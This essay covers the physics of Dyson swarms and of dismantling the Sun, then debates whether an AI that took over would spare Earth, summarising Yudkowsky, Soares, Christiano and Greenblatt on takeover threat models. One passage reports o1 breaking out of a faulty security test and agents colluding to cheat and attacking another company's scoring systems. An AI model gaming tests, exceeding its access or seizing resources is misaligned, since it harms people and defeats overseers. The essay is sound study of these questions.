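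Launching the probes would take the whole output of a complete swarm for these times, if the collectors turn a third of sunlight into power and the launchers use half of that. The calculation is based on two probes for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, at which a speck of dust could destroy a probe. The probes without rockets rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which is enough only on trips to the most distant galaxies.

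The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion case and assume a replicator that weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose that weight by comparison with acorns and other seeds. With the 500-tonne replicator, which is based on a detailed design that Freitas published in 1980, the time rises to 11,400 years.

Building the fusion probes would not require dismantling Earth, whether they carried the light replicator or the heavy one. With the light replicator, all the probes together would weigh 2.3 × 10^13 kilograms, as much as an asteroid less than three kilometres across. With the heavy one, they would weigh about two-fifths as much as Ceres. Launching them would require a Dyson swarm, but Mercury can supply the material for it.

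The distances the probes can travel also put a limit on the cost of delay. A probe launched a year late at 80 percent of light speed ends up at most 0.8 light-years short of where it would have got to. The fusion probes reach about 7.6 billion light-years, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses at most

3 × 0.8 / (7.6 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^-10

of the galaxies in reach. That is one galaxy every four years, out of 762 million. At 99 percent of light speed, the loss is just under one galaxy a year out of 4.1 billion.

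If keeping Earth habitable in the early years slowed the project by a decade, the builder would lose two or three galaxies. Taking Earth apart with its surface at 1,000 K would take 270,000 years, and a builder that waited that long before launching any probes would lose up to 65,000 galaxies, or 0.009 percent of the total. Both losses are small, but a builder that wanted distant galaxies would avoid the larger one by launching its probes first and deciding about Earth afterwards.

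Delay could matter far more to an optimizer with a different goal. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait, a year's delay would lose it about 30 million times as much value as the lost galaxies do. It would have a strong reason to use up Earth's surface while its factories were still there. It would have much less reason to take the interior because, unless it solved the heat problem, most of that material would arrive thousands of years too late to be worth anything.

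## Taking the Sun apart

The Sun holds 99.86 percent of the solar system's mass. A Dyson swarm leaves that mass in place and collects only the light. The Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen a second, whether or not the power is used. It holds enough hydrogen to continue at that rate for 75 billion years, but most of this lies outside the core, where it is too cool to fuse. In about 5 billion years the core will run out of hydrogen and the Sun will begin to swell into a red giant.

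Some writers therefore regard a swarm as a temporary step toward a larger project. *The Future* (2025), a thought experiment, proposes that advanced civilizations would dismantle their stars and fuse the hydrogen over trillions of years, only as they needed power.

### How to lift gas off a star

In 1985, David Criswell, who had studied how dust moves on the Moon, proposed removing gas from the Sun and called it star lifting. His proposal was a chapter in a book that grew out of a 1983 conference at Los Alamos, according to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Migration and the Human Experience* (2006).

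The Sun already loses a little gas as the solar wind, and star lifting would increase and steer that flow. Stations in a ring around the Sun's equator would fire beams of charged particles at one another, forming a huge loop of electric current. The loop's magnetic field would channel escaping gas into two jets, one above each pole. To drive out more gas, the operators would repeatedly switch off the current, let the stations fall toward the Sun, and switch it back on. Each time the field returned, it would stop the fall and squeeze the Sun's outer layers, pushing gas out through the jets.

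Centauri Dreams' *Moving a Civilization* (2026) describes the physicist Matthew Caplan's proposal to heat the Sun's surface with mirrors and use the gas as fuel for an engine that moves the Sun. The mirrors would send sunlight back to one region, so the Sun's power would have to leave through a smaller, hotter area. Light can push hot gas off a star much as it holds up a statite, but ionised gas has about 40,000 times as much mass as a statite for each square metre that catches light. To lift gas by this push alone, the Sun's whole output would have to leave through about one 40,000th of its surface, at some 80,000 K.

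An older scheme in Freitas uses a gamma-ray laser to strike a star on one side and then the other until most of it has streamed away. The laser would have a power of at least 10^15 watts. At 10^15 watts, even with no losses, it would lift only five tonnes a second, and removing the Sun would take about 10^19 years.

### The energy bill

With M and R for the Sun's mass and radius, lifting a kilogram clear of its surface takes

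GM / R = 1.33 × 10^20 / 6.96 × 10^8 ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 J

which is about 3,000 times as much as from Earth's surface. Published figures disagree with this by large factors. Harry lists a tenth of it. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, use the right value for one scenario but borrow one a hundred times too high for another.

Lifting a kilogram of material from the Sun takes 1.9 × 10^11 joules, so the Sun's whole output could lift 6.3 × 10^22 kilograms a year, a little less than the Moon's mass. Only about 1.4 percent of that would be heavier than helium, or roughly one Ceres a year. Obtaining each kilogram of this heavier material would take 14 million megajoules, compared with 36,000 from Jupiter and 38 from Earth. A builder that wants rock and metal would therefore dismantle the planets long before the Sun.

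Fuel is a better reason to lift gas. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium turns 0.7 percent of its mass into energy. This releases about 6.4 × 10^14 joules, enough to lift 3,300 kilograms off the Sun.

For a Sun of uniform density, the binding energy formula gives 2.3 × 10^41 joules, or 19 million years of solar output. The real Sun has most of its mass near the centre, which raises the figure to roughly 6 × 10^41 joules, or 50 million years of output. The heat already in its gas could supply about half of that, so taking the Sun apart at today's output would probably take about 25 million years.

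But the output would not stay at today's level. A star's light falls roughly with the fourth power of its mass, while its radius shrinks roughly in proportion, so the energy to lift a kilogram hardly changes. If the builder has only sunlight to work with, and the Sun settles at each new mass, the time to reduce it to a fraction f of its present mass is

t = (GM² / RL) × (1/f³ − 1) / 3

where L is today's output and the first bracket comes to 31 million years. Removing half the Sun would take about 73 million years. Stars below about two-fifths of the Sun's mass fade less steeply, but getting down to a tenth would still take nearly 2 billion years. Anyone in a hurry would have to fuse some of the lifted hydrogen.

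### The case for "eating" the Sun

Jessica Taylor (2025), in *On Eating the Sun*, predicts that something will take the Sun apart within 10,000 years. Taylor argues that an AI far more intelligent than humans would turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, their supporting machinery, and fuel.

The argument starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", the best computer that physics allows with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change from one distinguishable state to another. For a system with energy E, the limit is

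2E / πħ changes per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which allows about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Energy also limits memory. A computer that never erases data can in principle run on very little power, so Taylor concludes that a builder needs far more energy to make computers out of than to run them. Nearly all the mass-energy within four light-years is in the Sun.

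Lloyd's limit applies to a machine that can compute with all the energy in its matter. The laptop he describes would be a fireball at hundreds of millions of degrees, while an ordinary chip uses almost none of that energy. The Sun's hydrogen and helium are also poor material for computers made of ordinary atoms until they are fused into heavier elements. Taylor's argument therefore holds only if the computers run close to the physical limits or the builder wants the Sun mainly as fuel.

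Taylor expects the Sun to be dismantled in haste whether many agents compete or a single power is in control. Competing agents would each want the Sun's mass quickly, because those with more machines have an advantage. A single coordinated power might be more cautious about irreversible steps, but Taylor thinks it would still go ahead, because it could later convert the machines into other machines. The essay also suggests that "eating the Earth" first would provide more than enough computing power to work out how to dismantle the Sun.

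Commenters objected that the essay hardly defends its timetable. One pointed out that the Sun's binding energy equals about 20 million years of its output, and that dismantling it much faster than that would produce a great deal of waste heat. Someone replied that they were confident a superintelligence would find a way within 10,000 years, but didn't describe one.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Lifting half the Sun takes about 1.9 × 10^41 joules. The next table assumes that the machinery gives off as much energy in heat as it uses for lifting, that the heat spreads evenly, and that Earth stays where it is and absorbs 70 percent of what reaches it. The table leaves out the Sun's own light.

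| Time to remove half the Sun | Lifting power, in solar outputs | Earth's radiating temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million years | 1 | 255 K, as today |
| 1 million years | 16 | 510 K |
| 100,000 years | 160 | 900 K |
| 10,000 years | 1,600 | 1,600 K |
| 5 years | 3 million | 10,700 K |

On Taylor's schedule, Earth's surface would be hot enough to melt many kinds of rock. To give off no more waste heat than the Sun's current output, the machines could lose at most 0.06 percent as much energy as they used for lifting. Fusing just 0.015 percent of the Sun's mass would supply enough energy for the work.

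Another commenter thought most people would not want the Sun dismantled. The commenter argued that under any government that was even loosely democratic, many people would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and having children there, and that the cultures that did so would be the ones to last. The commenter expected humans to dismantle the Sun only for some very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship coming to power. Others replied that majorities have often opposed things that turned out well, and that lamps could make life on Earth feel much the same. These preferences matter only if humans, or an AI that cares about them, make the decision.

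One participant in the discussion also estimated that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies out of reach. That share of all galaxies agrees with the estimate for Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes. However, those probes need the power of a swarm but not the Sun's matter, so a builder could launch them first and keep the Sun.

The Sun burns its hydrogen too slowly to make the decision about dismantling it urgent. In 10,000 years it uses about one part in 7.5 million of its hydrogen, and a swarm would collect the energy released. Burned fuel is gone for good, which is why one commenter called dismantling the Sun the cautious choice, but the amount lost is tiny.

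### Less Sun, or a Sun farther away

Star lifting can change Earth's distance from the Sun as well as the Sun's brightness. Scoggins and Kipping explain that Earth's orbit does not change if the removed gas stays inside it and is evenly arranged. If the gas leaves the solar system slowly, Earth drifts outward, and its distance grows in inverse proportion to the Sun's mass. Sunlight on Earth then falls with roughly the sixth power of the Sun's mass instead of the fourth.

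| Share of the Sun removed | Sunlight left if the gas stays | Sunlight left if the gas goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 96% | 94% |
| 10% | 66% | 53% |
| 50% | 6% | 1.6% |

These figures assume that removal takes tens of millions of years or longer, so the Sun has time to adjust. By the fourth-root rule, removing 0.1 percent of the Sun would cool Earth by 0.3 or 0.4 degrees, so the commenter who suggested taking that amount was nearly right that it would have no effect on Earth. The builder would gain more than 300 times Earth's mass, nearly all of it hydrogen and helium. Removing a tenth of the Sun would cool Earth by 25 to 40 degrees, not counting any effects from ice or clouds.

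Star lifting would help Earth if done slowly enough, because removing mass can cancel the Sun's gradual brightening. Scoggins and Kipping calculate that this would initially mean removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, which would use 0.03 percent of the Sun's energy output, and would add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's main hydrogen-burning life. In a simulation by Harry, removing mass two and a half times as fast kept Earth in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

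A more drastic plan in *Lazarus Stars* would reduce the Sun to a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass. Red dwarfs burn slowly and mix their fuel, so this one could last about 5 trillion years, or 50 trillion if the builder kept adding the stored gas. It would still give off some 2 million times as much power as Earth receives now. But at its present distance, Earth would get only about a thousandth of its present sunlight, and mirrors would have to gather the rest.

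Somebody would also have to store the gas. The Sun has the mass of about 1,050 Jupiters, and a ball of hydrogen and helium heavier than about 80 Jupiters would become a star. Scoggins and Kipping admit that keeping so much material in stable orbits takes "a leap of the imagination".

### Lighting Earth without the Sun

A gap in a swarm sustains life on Earth only while the Sun still shines. Without sunlight or infrared from a swarm, Earth would eventually cool to about 35 K, so lamps would have to supply heat as well as visible light.

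Replacing everything Earth gets from the Sun takes 173,000 terawatts, or 5.5 × 10^24 joules a year. The hydrogen needed for that is

5.5 × 10^24 / 6.4 × 10^14 ≈ 8.5 × 10^9 kg a year

or 8.5 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the hydrogen that industry makes today. It works out at 270 kilograms a second. Harry gives 300, but for reactors that burn a mixture of helium and hydrogen, which releases only a fifth as much energy per kilogram and would require about 1,300.

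A builder would have to set aside about one part in 47 billion of the Sun's mass to light Earth for the 5 billion years before the Sun begins to swell. The last column of the table allows for reactors that turn half their energy into electricity and lamps that turn half of that into light.

| Fuel | Energy (J) | Light for Earth, no losses | Light for Earth, three-quarters lost |
|---|---|---|---|
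| Deuterium in Earth's oceans | 1.6 × 10^31 | 3 million years | 700,000 years |
| Hydrogen with the mass of Ceres | 6 × 10^35 | 110 billion years | 27 billion years |
| Deuterium in Jupiter | 2 × 10^37 | 4 trillion years | 1 trillion years |
| Harry's fuel from the giant planets | 4.9 × 10^40 | 9 × 10^15 years | 2 × 10^15 years |
| All the Sun's hydrogen | 9 × 10^44 | 1.7 × 10^20 years | 4 × 10^19 years |

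The rows for ordinary hydrogen depend on a reactor nobody knows how to build. In *Set the controls for the heart of the sun*, Carl Feynman (1997) wanted to burn the Sun's whole mass by controlled fusion, much faster than the Sun does, but warned that a reactor might not be able to run on protons, the nuclei of ordinary hydrogen. Two protons fuse only if one of them turns into a neutron as they collide, which is so rare that the Sun produces less heat per kilogram than a human body. Deuterium fusion doesn't need this conversion, and Jupiter has enough deuterium to light Earth for longer than the Sun could. A builder without proton reactors could also leave a red dwarf burning and use it to light Earth.

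Earth needs the same amount of power however fast the builder uses the rest of the fuel, so its share of the total is larger if the builder uses the fuel slowly. Earth now receives 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output. If a builder spread the Sun's hydrogen evenly over a trillion years, lighting Earth would take 6 billionths of the power, even with perfect lamps. Over 100 trillion years, it would take 600 billionths.

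## Whether an indifferent AI would spare Earth because it costs little

The builder of a Dyson swarm could keep Earth lit with a few billionths of the Sun's power. Some people conclude that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone even if it didn't care about the people there, because it could use the rest of the solar system. The argument is common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Its best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

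### $77 out of $170 billion

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), accepts that Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. He compares this to the same fraction of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, which comes to $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He might spend that much on an expensive cookie, but his desire for the cookie would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

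An AI that left a gap in its swarm would have slightly less power for everything else it wanted. Letting sunlight reach Earth is a reason to leave the gap only if the AI values something that lives there.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison only to reject the step from "the solar system is large" to "an AI will leave us alone even if it is not aligned", meaning even if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. He says that showing an AI would care nothing for humans takes a different and longer argument, and he doesn't claim that Arnault has never done any good. He adds that an AI that wanted people to live wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

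The argument is sound within those limits. It also shifts the dispute to how much an AI would value Earth and how much it would have to give up to spare it.

### One inequality

Let R be the AI's resources, c the part it gives up by sparing Earth, and U(R) the value it gets from having R. Let V be the value it puts on Earth staying habitable. The AI spares Earth if

V > U(R) − U(R − c)

If value grows in proportion to resources, dividing both sides by U(R) gives

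v > c / R

where v is V as a share of the value of everything the AI has. For a completely indifferent AI, v is zero, and any price at all is too high. Yudkowsky's critics mostly grant this. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), expects everyone to die if AIs hold all the power and have no motive of any kind to keep people alive.

An AI could have reasons other than kindness to spare Earth. V, the value to the AI of sparing it, can include what the AI might learn from living things, or a payment from someone else who wants humans to survive. Any danger that humans pose to the AI reduces V.

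Yudkowsky's $77 is the share of Arnault's fortune that matches the share of sunlight reaching Earth. A simple gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would take up one part in 73,000 of the swarm, which corresponds to $2.3 million of Arnault's fortune. Using lamps to light Earth instead would lower that to about $460. These figures leave out the resources needed to keep the swarm's heat away from Earth.

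The AI would face a different tradeoff years earlier, while nearly all its factories were still on Earth. To keep the planet habitable, it would have to stop expanding there after about six years of doubling every year, and build its new factories in space.

If factories in space were as cheap and productive as factories on the ground, this would cost nothing, because the total would keep doubling on schedule. In practice the AI would lose some time. With a doubling time T, a delay of D leaves it with less than it would otherwise have had, by a share of

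1 − 2^(−D/T)

If industry doubles once a year, a one-month delay leaves it about 6 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. If it doubles every 16 days, which Binder estimates is the fastest growth that solar power on Earth would allow, the same delay leaves it 73 percent smaller.

The next table compares these losses. The last column assumes that the AI wants the 762 million galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes could reach, and that each galaxy has 100 billion stars like the Sun.

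| What the AI gives up | Share of what it owns at the time | Same share of $170 billion | Share of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light Earth receives | 4.5 × 10^-10 | $77 | 6 × 10^-30 |
| A gap that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10^-5 | $2.3 million | 2 × 10^-25 |
| One month, doubling every year | 5.6% | $9.5 billion | 3 × 10^-11 |
| One month, doubling every 16 days | 73% | $124 billion | 3 × 10^-11 |

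The early halt is the AI's largest loss by either measure. Greenblatt thinks the slowdown is probably the main loss from keeping people alive, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers the side effects of rapid industry on Earth much more important than the Dyson sphere. Both guess that protecting people would delay the AI by about a month, and probably less than a year. Neither bases that figure on a plan for moving industry into space, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

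The last column applies to a patient AI with no rivals, and every loss in it is tiny. If the AI is in a hurry or in a race, the second column applies instead, and sparing Earth means giving up a large part of all it owns.

### Could people pay for their sunlight?

People might hope to trade their labor to the AI for sunlight. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, the first needs only 25 hours and the second 45.

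The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will go on existing, so it compares trading with working alone, not with taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their hay, and many were slaughtered for glue. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but trade would not always have made the Europeans richer than taking the land did.

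Earth's sunlight is about 20 megawatts for each person alive. Ordinary solar panels could turn that into about 4 megawatts of electricity, enough for a small data centre. To pay for the light in full, the average person would have to produce something the AI values more than anything it could do with that data centre. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce something that valuable, and it is hard to think of what it would be.

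One commenter objected that this assumes taking has no downside. Billionaires pay workers far more than $77, and countries with almost no army mostly keep their land, because fighting is usually more expensive than a deal. AIs will also start out inside a system of laws and contracts, and unlike horses, people can negotiate. Under the inequality, if seizing Earth's sunlight carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, the AI's expected loss would exceed the value of the light.

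But letting people live is also risky for the AI. Soares argues that a species that has just built one superintelligence could build another, so getting rid of the people is easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would take only a small fraction of a trillionth of the AI's resources. Shulman is right about an AI that already has a swarm. If guarding each of 8 billion people took one kilowatt, the total would be 8 terawatts, or 2 × 10^-14 of the Sun's output. But 8 terawatts is two-fifths of the power the world uses now, so guarding everyone would take a large share of the power available to an AI that had only just taken over.

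The argument that AIs would spare Earth to avoid a fight is therefore strongest while they are weak enough to fear resistance, and it weakens as they become more powerful. By the time anyone can build a swarm, a bargain that depends on human strength will probably no longer hold. Commenters also pointed out that if AIs produced everything while people lived on investments and taxes, the AIs would have a shared interest in changing the rules.

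### Would an AI want all the sunlight?

Everything so far assumes that more resources are always worth something to the AI. If its goal were easy to satisfy, U(R) would stop rising at some point, and the AI would lose nothing by giving up c. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* notes that some goals don't lead an agent to want control of everything, because they are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future.

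Yudkowsky argues that a company that built a contented AI would build another one. If an OpenAI model escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and try again. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others go on to found more companies.

The odds favour Yudkowsky if there are many AIs and nobody restrains them. If each new superintelligence has a 90 percent chance of being content with little, the chance that all of the first twenty are content is only 12 percent. This calculation assumes that the AIs are independent, but models from the same few companies would not be. Contented AIs might also join forces to restrain a greedy one.

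He also argues that training on hard problems produces persistence. His example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, which had to break into a computer as a security test. The target had failed to start because of a fault in the test, so o1 searched the network, found an exposed control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret file. Later models have gone much further. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents, many with impossible tasks, worked together for days on ways to cheat and attacked another company's systems for clues about the scoring.

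This is good evidence that companies build AIs that don't give up easily, but an AI can be persistent at a task without wanting unlimited resources. It might do whatever it takes to pass a test, for example, and have no further goals after passing.

Yudkowsky also uses the chess program Stockfish as an example. It competes for every pawn without any emotion, because taking pawns is part of its general search for winning positions, and a version that let its opponent have a few would be more complicated to build. A commenter offered a counterexample from the board game Hex. A program that learned Hex with winning as its only reward tends to take longer than necessary to finish once its win is certain. Its developers tried to speed it up by penalizing long games, but the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse.

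Whether a system takes everything depends on whether its goal can be fully achieved. If it can, the system can be wasteful with anything that doesn't affect the result. This is only partly reassuring, since the Hex program still never lets its opponent win, and an AI might take extra resources to make success slightly more certain.

Yudkowsky's more technical argument concerns goals with many parts. Suppose that training gives an AI a hundred separate wants, so that

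U(R) = u₁(R) + u₂(R) + ... + u₁₀₀(R)

Suppose an AI maximizes the sum of its scores on a hundred goals. Ninety-nine of the scores may level off once the AI has a few gigawatts. But if even one keeps rising, the AI can always do slightly better with more power, which is enough reason to enclose the Sun.

Even an AI with no such want might not stay harmless. *Can we just make it lazy?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a very lazy person who finds an easy way to make a hard-working servant, which may be the laziest thing to do. Similarly, an AI that accepts any plan that is good enough has no reason to reject one that includes building an AI that never stops.

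This shows that a lazy AI could build a tireless one, but not that it usually would. Many plans that are good enough involve no successor, and building one is a risky way to get a modest job done. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a stable limit on effort is hard to train. *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same supplement, considers a large international project that penalizes AIs for doing more than a task needs. They predict that the project would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail once the AI became able to cure cancer or modify itself, because "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler design than "push a little, but not too much". They present this as a lesson from past research, though the Hex program suggests that the lesson has exceptions.

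In a conversation with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes another kind of limit. He suggests training AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work and creating institutions that let people and AIs make contracts both sides can trust. Suppose a modest payment gives an AI 95 percent of the satisfaction it could ever have. An attempt to seize power that succeeds nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing, would give it at most 90 percent on average, so it would do better to accept the payment.

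That could prevent a takeover, but it would protect Earth less well afterwards. Once an AI could take the sunlight without risk, it would have no gamble to avoid, and it might sacrifice a planet it didn't care about to gain even the last 5 percent of its satisfaction.

An AI whose goals concern only the near future has no motive to reach distant galaxies, but if it is already in power, it has a reason to use Earth's surface at once. Greenblatt points out that such an AI is at least less likely to seize power, because much of what it wants would lose its value before it had finished doing so.

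### How little care would be enough

Yudkowsky's picture of goals with a hundred parts also supports his critics' case, because the more unrelated things an AI wants, the more likely it is that one of them involves people. Christiano makes this argument directly. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that few plausible accounts of an AI's mind would justify confidence that it doesn't care about humans at all.

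An AI would need to care about humans only very slightly to spare Earth. Christiano estimates that it could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods that most people don't believe in and treating animals a little better than it has to. He estimates that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. If so, anyone who is sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth must expect it to be over a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know.

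Rich people also pay for things they have no use for. By one commenter's count, Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which is 0.06 percent of his $170 billion. That percentage is 1.3 million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, and 43 times the price of the gap. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, paid to have rocket engines from the Apollo Moon missions raised from the ocean floor.

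Yudkowsky would answer that Arnault and Bezos picked those causes themselves. If Arnault gave $77 each to things at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible recipients than that. Earth would benefit from an AI's generosity only if the AI picked Earth as one of its causes.

An AI might treat humans differently from other causes it could spend resources on. Humans already exist, so it has to decide what happens to them, whereas it may never even consider most possible causes. Humans also made it. One commenter proposed a different comparison, in which you own a business that earns $77 a year, Arnault takes it over and builds it into one that earns $170 billion, and you ask him for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Many people would expect him to agree. Another commenter replied that earlier generations of AI could make the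 same claim on their successors, and that only humans find humans so special.

The comparison with a pension is fairer than the comparison with a stranger's request, because Earth already has its sunlight. But it relies on a sense of gratitude or fairness, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would have one.

Today's models give some grounds for hope. They learn from human writing, which is full of people who care about one another, and developers reward them for behaving kindly. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from an unusual set of causes that machine learning will not repeat, such as the need to trade favours with neighbours and brains too limited to track exactly who owed what. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten separate accidents each made humans a little kinder, he argues, kindness can't depend on one rare accident, and AIs will have accidents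 of their own. Christiano's reasoning seems better. It makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI would not care at all, though it gives no way to calculate how much the AI would care.

An AI might also keep people alive for reasons that have nothing to do with liking them:

- It might study the biosphere, which holds the results of billions of years of evolution. But an AI could finish learning, or keep a record and discard the original.
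- It might suspect that it is in a simulation, where someone is testing how it treats its makers. A suspicion of more than one in two billion would already outweigh the light Earth receives, if failing the test cost it everything.
- It might expect to meet aliens who would pay for living humans, or who would distrust an AI that had killed its creators. Soares thinks such a buyer would more likely receive stored brain scans, which would not require leaving Earth alone.

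The second and third reasons depend on beings that nobody has ever observed, but even a small probability that they exist could be enough to persuade the AI to leave Earth its sunlight, because it would give up so little by doing so. It would give up more by halting early.

### When a little care fails

Greenblatt expects most AIs to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but describes three cases in which that motive would not save them.

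Impatience is one. If an AI values everything at a rate δ less for each year it has to wait, a delay of D years costs it a share of about δD. Suppose it cares enough about people to give up a millionth of what it has. A month's delay then costs too much if

δ > 10^-6 × 12 = 1.2 × 10^-5 per year

or 0.0012 percent. At 1 percent a year, which is modest by human standards, the month would cost about 800 times as much as the AI was willing to pay. An AI that cared at the level of a billionth would need to be almost perfectly patient.

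Competition has a similar effect. If two AIs start out equal and one pauses for a month, its rival ends up 6 percent larger if they double in size every year, and 3.7 times as large if they double every 16 days. If the larger one then takes everything, the kinder AI has lost all it had by pausing, and people gain nothing from its kindness. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to keep growth low. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead so quickly that such contests would be short.

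The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to all halt on Earth. They would all lose the same month, so none would fall behind, and the loss would drop back to about 3 × 10^-11 of everything in reach. AIs might be much better than governments at making and verifying such an agreement, but an AI that cared nothing for people would have to be given a reason to join.

The remaining possibility is that an AI sincerely prefers that humans live but never gets around to protecting them. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even ones that need few resources, because each takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks such neglect is possible but unlikely, partly because an AI in charge of a huge industrial expansion would have plenty of attention to spare.

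An AI might also kill large numbers of people to take power, well before it could capture Earth's sunlight. Caring slightly about people would do little to stop it, because sparing them at that stage would risk its whole future, not just the billionth it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight.

### Care that people would not choose

Even an AI that cares about people may not protect Earth, because it could keep them alive with fewer resources in other ways. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the planet would take more resources than keeping people in a shelter, which would take more than scanning their brains and running them as software. He estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and the software option about a trillionth.

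The inequality therefore has to compare Earth with the cheapest substitute the AI would accept. With v and p standing for the value and price of each, both as shares of what the AI has,

v(Earth) − v(substitute) > p(Earth) − p(substitute)

An AI that cared only about the number of living human bodies would gain nothing extra from preserving the planet. It could feed everyone in a shelter on 800 gigawatts and take the rest of Earth's sunlight, even though the planet would not survive.

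A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 points for each star it uses and gains 10 for each star it gives to people. If it killed 8 billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from using 8 million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star beyond what they needed to stay alive, because it would gain a hundred times as many points by using that star.

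*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, lists stranger outcomes. An AI that wanted "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish without safeguards, and humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. It might preserve humans but edit them, much as people who love nature would edit out the parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples, without predicting any of them, to argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that behaving well 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent good.

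Christiano finds this misleading because people who try to help a creature that can talk usually change their plan if the creature hates it. An AI that cared slightly about what people want could do the same, and it would not need a complete theory of human values to notice that they object to being killed or rewritten. Soares answered that the danger comes less from one hated plan than from a long series of steps that people accept one by one, ending in something they would have rejected at the start.

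Both can be right, because they are considering different failures. Asking people first would rule out the crudest results, including the loss of Earth's sunlight, which nearly everyone would refuse. It would do much less to prevent slow manipulation. During the exchange, Soares moved some way toward Christiano's view. He said that an AI with unintended goals might keep existing humans and warp them instead of killing them. He also accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on people in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

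Another commenter worried that if a trillionth of an AI's wants came from human compassion, another trillionth might come from human cruelty or the enjoyment of power, and those would take just as few resources to satisfy. Slight preferences about humans, including bad ones, matter more when acting on them takes so little.

### How far apart the estimates are

Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that an AI which took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. Together these give

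0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.7

or roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive is present and protects people from industrial expansion. After allowing for stronger motives and for deaths during the takeover itself, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and expects about half of all people to die. Christiano also gives takeover about an even chance of killing billions.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, and they expect it to consume Earth for resources. They allow that people might survive in some unusual way, but compare relying on that to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will save you.

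Most of the difference between these estimates comes from the guess about motive. The commenter who proposed the example with the stars followed Greenblatt's reasoning but gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. If that figure replaces 85 percent and the chance of failure stays at 20 percent, the chance that a small motive saves people falls from about 70 percent to between 8 and 12 percent. Halving what an AI would lose by leaving Earth its sunlight would change neither result.
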